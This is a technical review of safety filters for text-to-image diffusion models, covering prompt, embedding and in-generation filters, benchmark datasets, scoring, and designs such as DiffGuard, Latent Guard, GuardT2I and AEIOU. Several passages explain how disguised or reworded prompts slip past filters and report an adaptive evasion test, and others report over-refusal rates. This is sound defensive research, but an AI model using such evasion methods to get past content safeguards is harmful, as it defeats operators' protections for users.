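# Filtering unsafe images by prompt text or by signals from inside the image generator: robustness to disguised prompts

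## How a text-to-image system works and where a filter can sit

A text-to-image system, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E or Imagen, produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. Most rely on a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image remains. Many of these networks were trained on huge collections of internet pictures, so they can draw nudity, gore and other material that most operators do not want to serve. Operators therefore add filters, programs that check a request and block it if the result would break the rules.

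The simplest filters check the prompt, and users can often get past them by rewording it. Several research groups have responded by moving the filter inside the image generator. They argue that an unsafe image has to form somewhere in the model's computations, however the prompt is worded, so a filter placed there should catch it. How far this is true, and how early in the process the filter can catch the image, depends on how the generator works.

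### From prompt to picture

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) describes four stages in how Stable Diffusion turns a prompt, such as "a red car parked on a beach", into an image. First, a text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), up to 77. This list is the prompt's embedding, c in the formulas below. Second, the program fills an array with random numbers determined by a single number, the seed. Third, a network called the denoiser removes noise from that array, typically in 50 passes. Fourth, a decoder turns the cleaned array into pixels.

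In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained one network to compress images and another, the decoder, to restore them. They ran the diffusion on the compressed version, called the latent. With a downsampling factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes an array of 64 by 64 cells. They wanted to reduce computation, since they estimated that a diffusion model working directly on pixels took about five days to make 50,000 samples on one A100 graphics processor. The decoder runs only once, at the end.

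The denoiser learns from real images to which the training program has added noise. In the scheme of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, noise accumulates over 1,000 steps, and the noisy version at step t is

x_t = √(ᾱ_t) · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean image (or its latent), ε is random noise of the same size, and ᾱ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as t grows. The equation mixes the image and the noise, giving the image less weight and the noise more at every step. Each step s has a noise level β_s, and ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1 − β_s) up to step t. Ho and colleagues let β rise evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those values, the image has a weight of 0.28 and the noise 0.96 at step 500, and the image's weight is below 0.01 at step 1,000.

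The formula jumps straight to any step without simulating the ones before. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the reason: each step shrinks the signal by a known factor and adds independent Gaussian noise, and independent Gaussian noises add up to one Gaussian noise. Training can therefore pick a step at random, mix the image accordingly, and hand the result to the denoiser together with t and the caption's embedding. The denoiser returns the predicted noise,

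ε_θ(x_t, t, c)

which is an estimate of ε given the noisy array, the step and the text. The θ stands for the network's learned weights, and training adjusts them to shrink the squared difference between estimate and truth.

Generation runs in the opposite direction. The update that Ho and colleagues use, with α_t short for 1 − β_t, is

x_(t−1) = [x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ] / √(α_t) + σ_t · z

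Each step subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise z, scaled by σ_t. Stable Diffusion usually covers the range of t in about 50 larger steps. In the equations, t falls towards zero as the picture emerges, but work on filters usually counts denoising steps up from the start, so the latent at "step 5 of 50" is still mostly noise.

Predicted noise may look like an odd thing for a filter to read. But the first equation, solved for x_0, gives

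estimate of x_0 = [x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ] / √(ᾱ_t)

So at every step, the latent and the predicted noise together give an estimate of the finished picture. Early estimates are rough because the model is extrapolating from very little signal, and they improve as the noise decreases.

### How the words steer the denoiser

The prompt affects the picture only through the embedding c, and two mechanisms give c its force. One is classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network with the conditioning information (a class label in their experiments, a caption in text-to-image systems) randomly blanked out part of the time, so that it can predict noise with or without it. At generation the system computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

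ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

The symbol ∅ is the empty prompt and s is the guidance scale. At s = 0 the text has no effect, at s = 1 the system uses the ordinary conditional prediction, and above 1 it goes past that prediction in the direction of the prompt. If one entry of the array is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 5 gives 0.7. Ho and Salimans write this as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one, so their w is s − 1, and a "guidance of 7" can mean s = 7 or w = 7. *Generative Models* (2026) lists GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted the method.

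Guidance requires two evaluations of the denoiser at each step, or 100 for a run of 50 steps. *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation* (2024) aims to reduce this number. Guidance also gives the designer of a filter a choice of signals. The bracketed difference isolates what the prompt contributes at that step. The unconditional prediction contains no information about the prompt at the first step, when the latent is only the seed's noise. At later steps, the prompt influences it only through the latent.

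The other mechanism is cross-attention, a type of layer inside the denoiser where text and latent meet. Rombach and colleagues define it as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

with Q = W_Q · φ(x_t), K = W_K · τ(prompt) and V = W_V · τ(prompt). The W matrices are learned, φ(x_t) is the denoiser's current representation of the latent, τ(prompt) is the text embedding, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. For each position in the latent, the layer scores how well that position matches each token. The softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the position then receives a blend of the tokens' value vectors in those proportions. A position with a high weight on "car" takes on car-like features.

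Researchers can plot these weights as a map. Liu and colleagues examined the last such layer in Stable Diffusion XL, whose 4,096 positions form a 64-by-64 grid, for the prompt "car". They found higher scores where the car would appear, even at early denoising steps. This single example doesn't measure reliability, but it shows why researchers look for content in these weights while the latent still resembles static.

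### Four places for a filter

A filter can sit at four points on this path.

| Filter | What it reads | Earliest point of refusal | Can the verdict change with the seed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | The words of the request | Before the image model starts | No |
| Embedding filter | The text encoder's vectors | After text encoding | No |
| In-generation filter | The latent, predicted noise or internal features | After part or all of a denoising step | Yes |
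| Image filter | The finished pixels | After decoding | Yes |

The last column matters because the same prompt can produce a harmless picture with one seed and an unsafe one with another. A filter in the first two rows must classify both cases the same way, however good it is. A prompt filter also receives no information about the image model, and an embedding filter receives information only about the text encoder, which different image models may share.

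Filters further down the table need more computation. Checking a prompt against a list of forbidden words takes almost none. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports that its embedding filter took around 1 millisecond per prompt when checking against 578 forbidden concepts, and about 35 milliseconds in the slowest configuration tested. Prompt filters can also be slow, however. A language model with 7 billion parameters, tested as a prompt filter for comparison, took 383 milliseconds.

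How long an in-generation filter takes depends on the step at which it acts. Wukong (Liu and colleagues) reached a verdict at step 10, after about 1.9 seconds on one A5000 graphics processor, compared with more than 10 seconds for generating the whole image and then classifying it. The paper's own component timings add up to only about 7.9 seconds for 50 steps and decoding, so part of the claimed fivefold speed-up must come from the time assumed for the image classifier. The filter also saves time only on refused requests, because a safe request runs to the end anyway and takes about 0.12 seconds longer.

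An image filter has the best evidence because it examines the image the user would receive, but every request needs a full generation before the filter can run. The filter is also easy to leave out. Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker of this type, but *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that the website lexica.art produced examples that the checker withholds, apparently without restriction.

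The claim about internal signals is true by construction at the last denoising step. The decoder computes the picture from the latent alone, so if a reworded prompt still produces an unsafe picture, the latent must contain the unsafe content. The open questions are how much of that content a latent or a noise prediction holds after one, five or ten steps, and whether a classifier trained on one collection of prompts still recognises it when the prompts come from another.

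### Kinds of prompt, kinds of label

Suppose a service forbids pictures of cars. An unaltered prompt, such as "A red car parked on a beach", is one from a dataset of forbidden requests that nobody has reworked to pass a filter. An implicit prompt, such as "Rush hour in a big city, seen from a bridge", doesn't mention cars, but the model will draw them whether or not the user wanted them. A disguised prompt is one that somebody has reworded or otherwise altered so that the filter passes it but the model still draws a car.

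The categories overlap because "unaltered" describes a prompt's history and "implicit" describes its wording. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides prompts more coarsely into "naive" and "adversarial", and describes naive prompts as explicit and easy to identify. That description is wrong for the dataset its naive prompts come from, as the dataset's statistics show.

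Labels also differ in their source. A prompt-based label comes from the dataset containing the prompt, while an image-based label comes from the picture the model produced, usually through an automatic classifier or a vision-language model (a system that answers questions about images). "Car keys on a kitchen table" might be labelled "car" because of its wording even if none of the resulting images shows a car. Under prompt-based labels, an in-generation filter that correctly lets those images through is marked wrong each time. Image-based labels avoid this problem but contain the mistakes of whatever does the labelling. Schramowski and colleagues judged images with two classifiers combined, and estimated that the pair wrongly flags roughly 9% of harmless pictures.

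### Three datasets

Much of this research takes its unsafe prompts from I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts". Schramowski and colleagues built it from Lexica, a public collection of prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion. They searched with 26 keywords and phrases covering seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity), took up to 250 results for each, and removed duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts. Because the search matched keywords to images rather than to prompt text, many I2P prompts look innocent, and a standard toxicity scorer flagged only 1.5% of them. The prompts also don't always produce unsafe images. When Liu and colleagues labelled newly generated images for the Wukong study, about a third were unsafe.

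I2P contains no safe prompts, so evaluators take them from MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) describes how people wrote its captions, and *From Show to Tell* (2021) reports that the collection has more than 120,000 images with five captions each. Users wrote I2P prompts to obtain an image, whereas MSCOCO captions plainly describe existing photographs. A classifier could therefore score well by distinguishing the two kinds of writing, or the two kinds of picture that result, and learn little about safety. This could affect the results of Yang and colleagues. They define the task as predicting whether the image will be unsafe, but their main tests count every I2P prompt as unsafe and every MSCOCO caption as safe, regardless of what the model generates.

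CoPro, which Liu and colleagues created for Latent Guard, controls for style much better. It has 226,104 prompts covering 723 harmful concepts. For each concept, a language model wrote an unsafe prompt and then a safe counterpart with only that concept removed. One version of the test set names the concept outright, another replaces it with a synonym, and a third contains disguised prompts. 145 of the concepts never appear in training, so filters can also be tested on unfamiliar ones. Its weakness is that all the text is synthetic and the labels are based on the prompts.

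### Scoring a filter

Most filters output a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system refuses. Imagine a filter that faces 100 unsafe and 100 safe requests, at three possible thresholds:

| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, refused | 6 | 90 | 95 |
| Unsafe, passed | 94 | 10 | 5 |
| Safe, refused | 1 | 12 | 20 |
| Safe, passed | 99 | 88 | 80 |
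| Accuracy | 52.5% | 89% | 87.5% |
| F1 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Accuracy is the share of all 200 verdicts that are right. Recall is the share of unsafe requests that the filter refuses, and precision is the share of refused requests that are actually unsafe. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. All of these measures change with the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the chance that a random unsafe request scores above a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It equals the area under the curve that plots recall against the share of safe requests refused. Joining the three points in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 0.91.

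This filter ranks requests well, giving unsafe ones higher scores than safe ones, but nearly all the scores fall below the 0.50 threshold. At that threshold, it performs barely better than a filter that lets everything through, which is exactly 50% accurate on a balanced set. Lowering the threshold fixes this without retraining.

Published comparisons show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues report that GuardT2I, an embedding filter, has an accuracy of 51.70% and an AUROC of 87.17% on their unaltered prompts. OpenAI's moderation service, used as a prompt filter, gets 57.50% and 88.88%. On SneakyPrompt, a set of disguised prompts, the gap between GuardT2I's accuracy and AUROC is wider, at 52.25% and 96.11%. Their own in-generation filter scores 93.25% and 97.81% on that set. It leads GuardT2I by 41 points in accuracy but by less than 2 in AUROC, because most of the apparent difference comes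 from where each threshold was set.

Evaluations set thresholds differently, so accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare. In the *Latent Guard* tests, Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold separately on each outside dataset for every method that has one. This is fair between those methods but easier than real use, where an operator must choose a threshold before seeing the traffic.

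AUROC is also limited because it averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. The false-positive rate at 95% recall is closer to practice. It is the share of safe requests the filter refuses when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unsafe ones, and it is 20% in the right-hand column. Mistakes make up a larger share of refusals when unsafe requests are rarer than the half assumed here. If 100 requests in 10,000 are unsafe, the same filter stops 95 of them but also refuses 1,980 harmless ones, so more than 95% of its refusals are mistakes.

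## Filters that read only the words of the prompt

An image service can filter prompts before they reach the generator. Four types of filter are common: word blacklists, trained text classifiers, moderation APIs and language models used as judges. They differ mainly in how much of the prompt they use.

### Four ways to judge a sentence

A blacklist is a set of forbidden terms. The program compares each word of the prompt with the list and refuses the prompt if any word matches. If "dog" is on the list, for example, it refuses "A dog asleep on a sofa". *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of risky requests, includes such a filter with a separate dictionary for each of 14 categories. Eight of the dictionaries have 20 terms each, but the one for political figures has 202 and the one for company logos has 440, because each figure or logo has to be listed by name.

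A text classifier learns from labelled examples instead. Its developers start with a small language model that already represents text as vectors, add a layer that turns those vectors into a score between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights until unsafe examples score high and safe ones score low. Because the score depends on all the words together, the classifier can learn that "hot dog" refers to food.

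A moderation API is a scoring service run by another company. The operator sends it the prompt and receives a score for each category of harm. OpenAI's is a widely used example. The operator has nothing to train, but can't inspect the model and has to accept the provider's categories, which are unlikely to include, for example, dogs.

With a language model as judge, the operator writes the rule in plain English ("refuse any request likely to produce a picture of a dog") and submits it with the prompt, and the model returns a label. This needs no training examples, and the operator can change the policy by editing a sentence. The drawback is the computation required. *InGuard* (2026), a report from a group at Alibaba, says that services that must answer in real time tend to use compact text models, whose small capacity limits their accuracy, while larger language models judge better but need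 more computation.

### DiffGuard, a trained text filter

In *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three small language models with 67, 82 and 125 million parameters. The largest took less than an hour and a half to train.

The dataset contains about 250,000 texts, roughly 60% of them safe. The safe texts include 40,000 image captions and 70,000 machine-written prompts for DALL·E. The unsafe texts include 41,000 scene descriptions from IMDb's guide for parents, 20,000 captions of explicit web images and 4,000 titles of gore videos. Another 66,000 texts are Wikipedia comments, of which 32% count as unsafe. All the labels are based on the prompts.

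Training minimises a weighted error:

Loss = −Σ [w_safe · (1 − y) · log(1 − ŷ) + w_unsafe · y · log(ŷ)]

Here y is 1 for an unsafe text and 0 for a safe one, and ŷ is the filter's score. Each class's weight is one minus its share of the data, which is about 0.4 for safe texts and 0.6 for unsafe ones. Missing an unsafe text therefore adds 1.5 times as much to the loss as an equally confident mistake on a safe one.

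The main test used 1,433 prompts from an earlier study. El Khader and colleagues report 92% accuracy and an F1 of 0.94 for the medium-sized version of DiffGuard, against 90% and 0.82 for the best rival. DiffGuard's two figures seem to be swapped. A later table gives the same version 94% accuracy and an F1 of 0.92, with 4.5% of safe prompts refused and 6.1% of unsafe ones missed. Accuracy has to lie between the share of unsafe prompts caught (93.9%) and the share of safe prompts passed (95.5%), which rules out 92%. If so, the lead in F1 is 0.10 instead of 0.12. More importantly, all four rivals are image filters, so the comparison doesn't show whether DiffGuard beats other prompt filters.

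The training data also lets the filter do well by recognising how each source writes, because nearly three-quarters of the texts come from sources that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. A test by El Khader and colleagues suggests that the filter partly does this. They built a set of 600 prompts, with 200 unsafe ones from the SneakyPrompt project and 400 safe ones mostly written by a language model. The medium version, trained on raw text, refused 52.2% of the safe prompts. They then put the same prompts into a uniform case and removed punctuation, numbers and web addresses, which barely changed the meaning. The filter now refused none of the safe prompts, but it missed 20.1% of the unsafe ones, up from 2.1%. Training on cleaned text made the filter steadier, and the large version then had error rates below 4% on both measures.

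This is weak evidence about disguised prompts. The one unsafe example that El Khader and colleagues print from that set is openly explicit, so the set may consist of unaltered prompts. They also tested disguised prompts from a collection called MMA-Diffusion, and every version that used cleaned text at some stage missed less than 2% of them. But this disguised text looks so unlike ordinary English that a filter could flag it without detecting its unsafe meaning. The test also wasn't adaptive, because nobody had tailored the prompts to DiffGuard.

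For comparison, the team tested a model of about 180 million parameters that had no training on unsafe prompts. It had been trained on 763,913 pairs of sentences to judge whether one follows from the other. An operator can use it as a filter by giving it the prompt and a statement such as "this text is about dogs", then refusing the prompt if the model judges that the statement follows. It reached 96% accuracy on the set of 600, the same as the best version of DiffGuard. On that set, at least, DiffGuard's 250,000 training texts brought no visible advantage over general language understanding.

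### Why prompt filters fail

Five requests to the dog-free service show different kinds of error.

| Request | Word blacklist | Language model told "no dogs" | What the generator draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog asleep on a sofa" | Refuses | Refuses | A dog |
| "A hot dog with mustard" | Refuses | Passes | No dog |
| "A whippet asleep on a sofa" | Passes, unless the list has the breed | Refuses | A dog |
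| "The start of a sled race in Alaska" | Passes | Refuses, if it considers what pulls the sleds | Dogs |
| "Sunday afternoon in the park" | Passes | Has to guess | A dog with some seeds, none with others |

The whippet prompt gets past the blacklist only because of its wording, as would a prompt that misspelled "dog". The sled race prompt contains no synonym for "dog" that could be added to the blacklist, because it implies dogs only through the reader's knowledge of sled races. Whether the park prompt produces an image with a dog depends on the model and the seed.

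Rewording a prompt affects trained classifiers less than it affects word lists, but it can still change their results. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 2,216 unsafe and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into five other varieties of English. A text classifier from 2022 flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Spelling mistakes that changed the text embedding by the same amount hardly affected the rate, so the classifier was reacting to features of the dialects and not to unfamiliar text in general. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated images from the prompts without a filter, the rewriting changed the images' average unsafety scores by less than 2 points on each of the two main image classifiers. No native speakers checked the rewritten prompts,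 although translating them back into standard English showed little change in meaning.

OpenAI's moderation API erred in the other direction, flagging only 0.2% of harmless prompts in standard English but catching just 30.0% of unsafe ones, and up to 4.6 percentage points fewer in dialect. The catch rate may be low partly because Kim and colleagues took their unsafe prompts from the T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark, which also counts logos and cartoon characters as risks, and a service built for harmful text may not cover those. Recent studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues, still find that simple rewording can get requests past deployed filters.

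Better training data can remove at least some of this sensitivity to wording. When Kim and colleagues retrained a small classifier on standard English alone, its false-positive rate on the dialects differed from its rate on standard English by 11.5 points on average. The gap disappeared when the training data contained equal amounts of all six varieties, and shrank to 0.12 points when only 1% of the data was dialect text. The task was easy, with accuracy close to 100%, because the unsafe and harmless prompts came from different collections. Real traffic would be harder to classify.

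Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, tested an openly available text classifier, also from 2022, on eight collections of unsafe prompts, with the threshold set so that it refused 5% of harmless ones. It caught between 10.9% and 45.7% of the unsafe prompts, depending on the collection. It caught the smallest share of the nudity prompts in I2P, whose often innocent wording made them harder to catch than any of the collections of disguised prompts. However, the labels were based on the prompts rather than the images, and many I2P prompts produce harmless images, so the classifier may have been right to allow some of the prompts it was counted as missing.

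A current language model should do better here, since it can work out what a described scene contains. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether prompts were harmful, and had people check 100 prompts in each of nine categories. In every category, people agreed with more than 92% of Gemini's "harmless" verdicts. This is encouraging, but Gemini had also written the prompts, and the test left out disguised ones. The figure also covers only prompts that Gemini judged harmless, so it doesn't measure how many harmless prompts Gemini would refuse.

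The same study answers that question indirectly. OVERT is a collection of harmless prompts that sound risky, chosen because another model tended to refuse them. DALL·E 3, which combines a language-model text filter with an image filter, refused 18.5% of a sample of 1,800 through its API, so the text filter refused at most that share. Li and colleagues found that the older classifier flagged 38.4% of 1,600 prompts from the collection. This suggests that language models have reduced the problem, but the service's policy also matters. The same product refused 51.7% when Cheng and colleagues used it through ChatGPT. These rates would be lower in everyday use, where fewer requests sound risky. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DALL·E 3 are also older than the best language models of 2026, which may well judge prompts more accurately.

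Better understanding can also make a filter block too much. If a filter meant to block images of dogs has learned where dogs usually appear, it will associate them with parks, farms, beaches and suburban streets. Refusing every scene that might include a dog would block a large share of innocent requests. To avoid that, the filter has to estimate how likely a dog is to appear in the image, which depends on facts that the prompt doesn't contain.

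### What the prompt leaves open

A filter that reads only the prompt gives the same verdict whichever model will draw the picture, but some models produce unsafe images from the same prompts more often than others. *InGuard* reports a test in which five current models each made one image per prompt and a vision-language model labelled the images. The share of unsafe images ranged across the models from 3.2% to 16.5% for the sexual prompts in I2P, and from 1.2% to 25.5% for MMA-Diffusion. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the text classifier had identical scores for five generators, but only because the labels were also based on the prompts. If they had labelled the images, the same verdicts would have been right more often for some generators than for others.

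Small changes to a model or its settings can affect how often it produces unsafe images. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained versions of one image model on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, then gave every version the same 10,000 prompts. The share of unsafe images rose from 16.6% for the version with no unsafe training pictures to 26.4% for the one with the most. Training the cleanest version further on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures raised its rate to 25.3%. *Haste Makes Waste* (2026) reports that cutting the number of denoising steps to 16 increased the rate of detected nudity by about 10% on average.

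An operator can deal with this part of the problem by generating images from many prompts with its own model and settings, labeling the images, and training a prompt filter on the results. The filter would then learn which prompts are risky for that model, although the operator would have to repeat this after every update.

The service, however, normally picks the seed at random for each request. According to *InGuard*, Six-CD, another benchmark, includes a prompt only if at least four out of five generations were unsafe, so a prompt can qualify even if it sometimes produces a safe image.

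Mixed results put a limit on what any prompt filter could achieve. Let q be the share of seeds with which a prompt produces an unsafe image on a particular model. A prompt filter has to give one verdict for all seeds. If it passes the prompt, it is wrong about a share q of the images, and if it refuses, it is wrong about 1 − q. The smallest possible error is therefore

min(q, 1 − q)

which is zero only if the seed makes no difference. If a prompt gives a dog with 4 seeds out of 16, for example, q is 0.25, and even a filter that knew this exactly would misjudge at least a quarter of the images. A stronger language model can bring a filter closer to this limit but can't move the limit itself.

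*VisualPrompter* (2025), a paper on improving prompts, seems to contradict this. It reports that using five different seeds barely changed the results of two image models, and argues that seeds affect layout much more than content. But those results are averages over more than a thousand prompts. If a dog appears in a tenth of the park pictures, the average will be about the same for every seed, even though different pictures contain the dog each time. The argument may also hold better for things the prompt names than for things it leaves open. "A dog asleep on a sofa" gives a dog with almost any seed, but the park scene includes one only with some seeds.

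The limit also assumes that the seed is unknown. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), an experiment with artists and laypeople, used a keyword filter and the same four seeds for every participant, so two people who typed the same prompt received the same four images. In a service like that, the prompt determines the images, and an operator could store the correct verdict for any prompt whose images it had already generated. For a new prompt, a filter would have the necessary information but would still need to predict the images, and the only sure way to find out what they show is to run the generator.

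How much the limit matters depends on the operator's aim. If the park prompt produces a dog one time in ten, a service that can't tolerate any dogs will refuse it, even though nine out of ten of the blocked images would have been fine. A more lenient service will allow the prompt and accept that one in ten of the images will contain a dog.

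## Latent Guard, GuardT2I and AEIOU: reading the text encoder's output

A prompt filter may interpret a request differently from the image model. The denoiser receives the prompt only as the embedding c. An embedding filter also reads c, so it works from the same information about the request as the denoiser.

Two prompts with identical embeddings would produce the same picture from any given seed, and an embedding filter would classify them the same way however different their wording. A disguised prompt can therefore get through only if its embedding differs from those of openly unsafe prompts. In practice it nearly always does, at least slightly, so the filter has to recognise new embeddings as unsafe. Three designs from 2024 attempt this. Latent Guard compares the embedding with a list of forbidden concepts, GuardT2I translates it back into text, and AEIOU examines the layers inside the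 encoder that produce it.

### Latent Guard: a blacklist of meanings

Latent Guard works like a word blacklist, except that it compares vectors instead of spellings. The operator lists forbidden concepts, such as "dog", and the image model's own text encoder turns each concept and each prompt into vectors. Comparing these directly works poorly, because most words in "A dog asleep on a sofa by the window" have nothing to do with dogs and dilute the match. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the mapping layer, to sit on top of the encoder. It checks a prompt against each concept in three steps:

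1. Cross-attention compares the concept's vectors with those of the prompt's tokens and gives most weight to the related tokens.
2. The layer blends the tokens in those proportions into one vector, h_p, which represents the prompt as read with that concept in mind.
3. A separate mapping turns the concept into a vector of the same length, h_c.

The system refuses the prompt if, for any concept on the list,

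1 − cos(h_c, h_p) < γ

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, and γ is the threshold. The operator can add or remove a concept without retraining.

The training uses CoPro's paired prompts. It pulls "A dog asleep on a sofa" towards the vector for "dog" and pushes away "A child asleep on a sofa" and the other prompts in the batch. When Liu and colleagues left out the safe prompts, the AUROC on disguised prompts fell from 0.908 to 0.587. The full training took about 30 minutes on one graphics card.

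On CoPro, Latent Guard's AUROC was 0.985 for prompts that named a familiar concept outright, 0.914 for synonyms and 0.908 for disguised prompts. For concepts absent from the training data, the figures were 0.944, 0.913 and 0.915. Rewording therefore weakens the filter, but much less than it weakens a word blacklist. On familiar concepts, disguising the prompts lowered Latent Guard's accuracy from 86.8% to 82.9% and the blacklist's from 80.5% to 58.7%.

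However, the test favoured Latent Guard, because Liu and colleagues chose disguised prompts whose embeddings lay close to those of the explicit originals, and an embedding filter should handle these best. On three other types of disguised prompt, Latent Guard's AUROC ranged from 0.881 to 0.955. A language model with 7 billion parameters, given only the text of the prompts, also beat Latent Guard on the main disguised set, with an accuracy of 86.7%. Its accuracy on the explicit prompts was only 74.7%, so it may have been reacting to the odd look of the disguised text.

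Two image classifiers flagged only about 23% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew from CoPro's unsafe prompts. The classifiers may have missed some of the listed concepts, but the share is low enough that success on CoPro mainly shows that a filter can find a concept in a sentence. A test on images gives more direct evidence. Without a filter, 36.5% of the pictures from I2P prompts were unsafe, compared with 6.6% with Latent Guard, so the filter stopped about four-fifths of the unsafe ones. Liu and colleagues don't report how many harmless pictures it stopped. On a mix of I2P prompts and MSCOCO captions, its accuracy was only 70.1%.

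The filter also depends heavily on its list of concepts. When Liu and colleagues removed half of them, accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion, another collection of prompts, fell from 79.4% to 60.0%. An operator who lists "dog" can expect the filter to recognise "whippet", but it may miss a prompt for a sled race in Alaska, which implies dogs but contains no obvious token for the cross-attention to pick out.

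### GuardT2I: translating the embedding back into words

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GuardT2I*, trained a language model to write out in English what an embedding means. They took 10 million captions from LAION-COCO, a large collection of captions for web images, and left them unfiltered so that the model would learn explicit vocabulary too. The text encoder turned each caption into an embedding c, and the language model learned to reproduce the caption from it by minimising

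Loss = −Σ log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1); c)

where y_t is the caption's t-th token. The loss is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability. This needs neither safety labels nor disguised prompts.

The filter translates each prompt's embedding into text and applies two checks. It refuses the request if the translation contains any of 25 forbidden words. If not, a second model scores how similar the translation is to the user's prompt, and the filter refuses the request if the score is below a threshold. For instance, "an image of a birthday gift certificate" was translated as "an image of a gift certificate for a birthday", scored 0.98 and passed. Suppose "dog" were a forbidden word, and a prompt that seemed unrelated to dogs had an embedding that led the image generator to draw one. Ideally, the translation would mention the dog, and the prompt would fail both checks.

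Yang and colleagues report that GuardT2I averaged an AUROC of 0.968 over six sets of unsafe prompts. It scored between 0.979 and 0.999 on the four disguised sets, 0.926 on I2P and 0.931 on I2P's sexual prompts. Its false-positive rate at 95% recall averaged 19% but varied much more, from 0.35% on Ring-A-Bell to 41.7% on P4D, both disguised sets. OpenAI's moderation API averaged 28% but did better than GuardT2I on P4D (25.4%) and SneakyPrompt (4.4%, against 6.5%). GuardT2I's lower average comes mostly from MMA-Diffusion and I2P.

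Most of the filter's performance comes from the similarity check. On four of the sets, the forbidden words alone gave an average AUROC of 0.597, the similarity check alone 0.946, and both together 0.956. So the filter mainly detects prompts that it can't reproduce. That makes sense for garbled text, but the similarity check alone also reached 0.924 on I2P, which consists of prompts that real users typed. Perhaps the translator learned from plain captions and reproduces other styles of prompt badly, whatever they describe, in which case the filter refuses prompts partly because they are unusual. Yang and colleagues found false alarms on prompts containing rare terms, which fits this explanation.

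The two checks take 59 milliseconds per prompt on an A800 graphics processor, compared with 17.8 seconds for generation in the same test. They can run while the image is being generated, so they need not delay accepted requests. GuardT2I is much larger than Latent Guard, though. It has 538 million parameters, about half as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and took about 768 hours of graphics-processor time to train.

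Yang and colleagues also ran an adaptive test on 100 prompts, in which a simulated opponent who knew the filter tried both to pass it and to obtain an unsafe image. As they put more weight on passing, the share of prompts that got through rose from 33% to 71%, but the share of those that produced an unsafe image fell from 36% to 13%. The best balance achieved both aims for 16% of prompts, and doubling the computation raised this to 24%. A real opponent could do better by trying several balances on the same prompt.

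### AEIOU: reading the encoder's hidden layers

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *AEIOU* that Latent Guard and GuardT2I read the text encoder too late. A text encoder is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, small units that gather information from across the prompt. Each layer mixes its heads' outputs and passes the result on, so by the last layer, one head's strong response to "dog" can be hard to distinguish from responses to "sofa" and "asleep".

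Wang and colleagues plotted the pooled embeddings of more than 35,000 prompts, each a single vector that summarises the whole prompt. The safe and unsafe prompts overlapped considerably. In plots of the outputs of individual attention heads, some heads separated the two groups clearly, and different heads responded to different kinds of unsafe content.

AEIOU therefore reads every head directly. It takes each head's output v at the last token, which in CLIP, the encoder used by many image models, is the only position with access to the full prompt. During training, it finds a direction for each head:

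u = S⁻¹ · (μ_unsafe − μ_safe)

The two μ terms are the head's average outputs for unsafe and safe training prompts, and S measures how much the outputs vary within each group. This is linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best separates two groups relative to their spread. A new prompt's score is the average, over all heads in all layers, of

(v · u) / |u|

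The filter refuses the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold close to zero. If an encoder had only three heads and they gave 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 for "A whippet asleep on a sofa", the score would be 0.4. The encoder already computes the head outputs, so the check adds only 0.64 milliseconds per prompt with a common version of CLIP and 6.7 milliseconds with T5, a larger encoder used in newer image models.

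Wang and colleagues trained AEIOU on 2,000 prompts drawn at random from their collection, then tested it and the two earlier filters on the rest.

| Result in the tests by Wang and colleagues | Latent Guard | GuardT2I | AEIOU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all prompts | 0.758 | 0.916 | 0.999 |
| Unsafe prompts refused | 50.2% | 71.0% | 98.3% |
| Safe prompts refused | 14.0% | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| SneakyPrompt refused | 24.3% | 88.4% | 99.0% |
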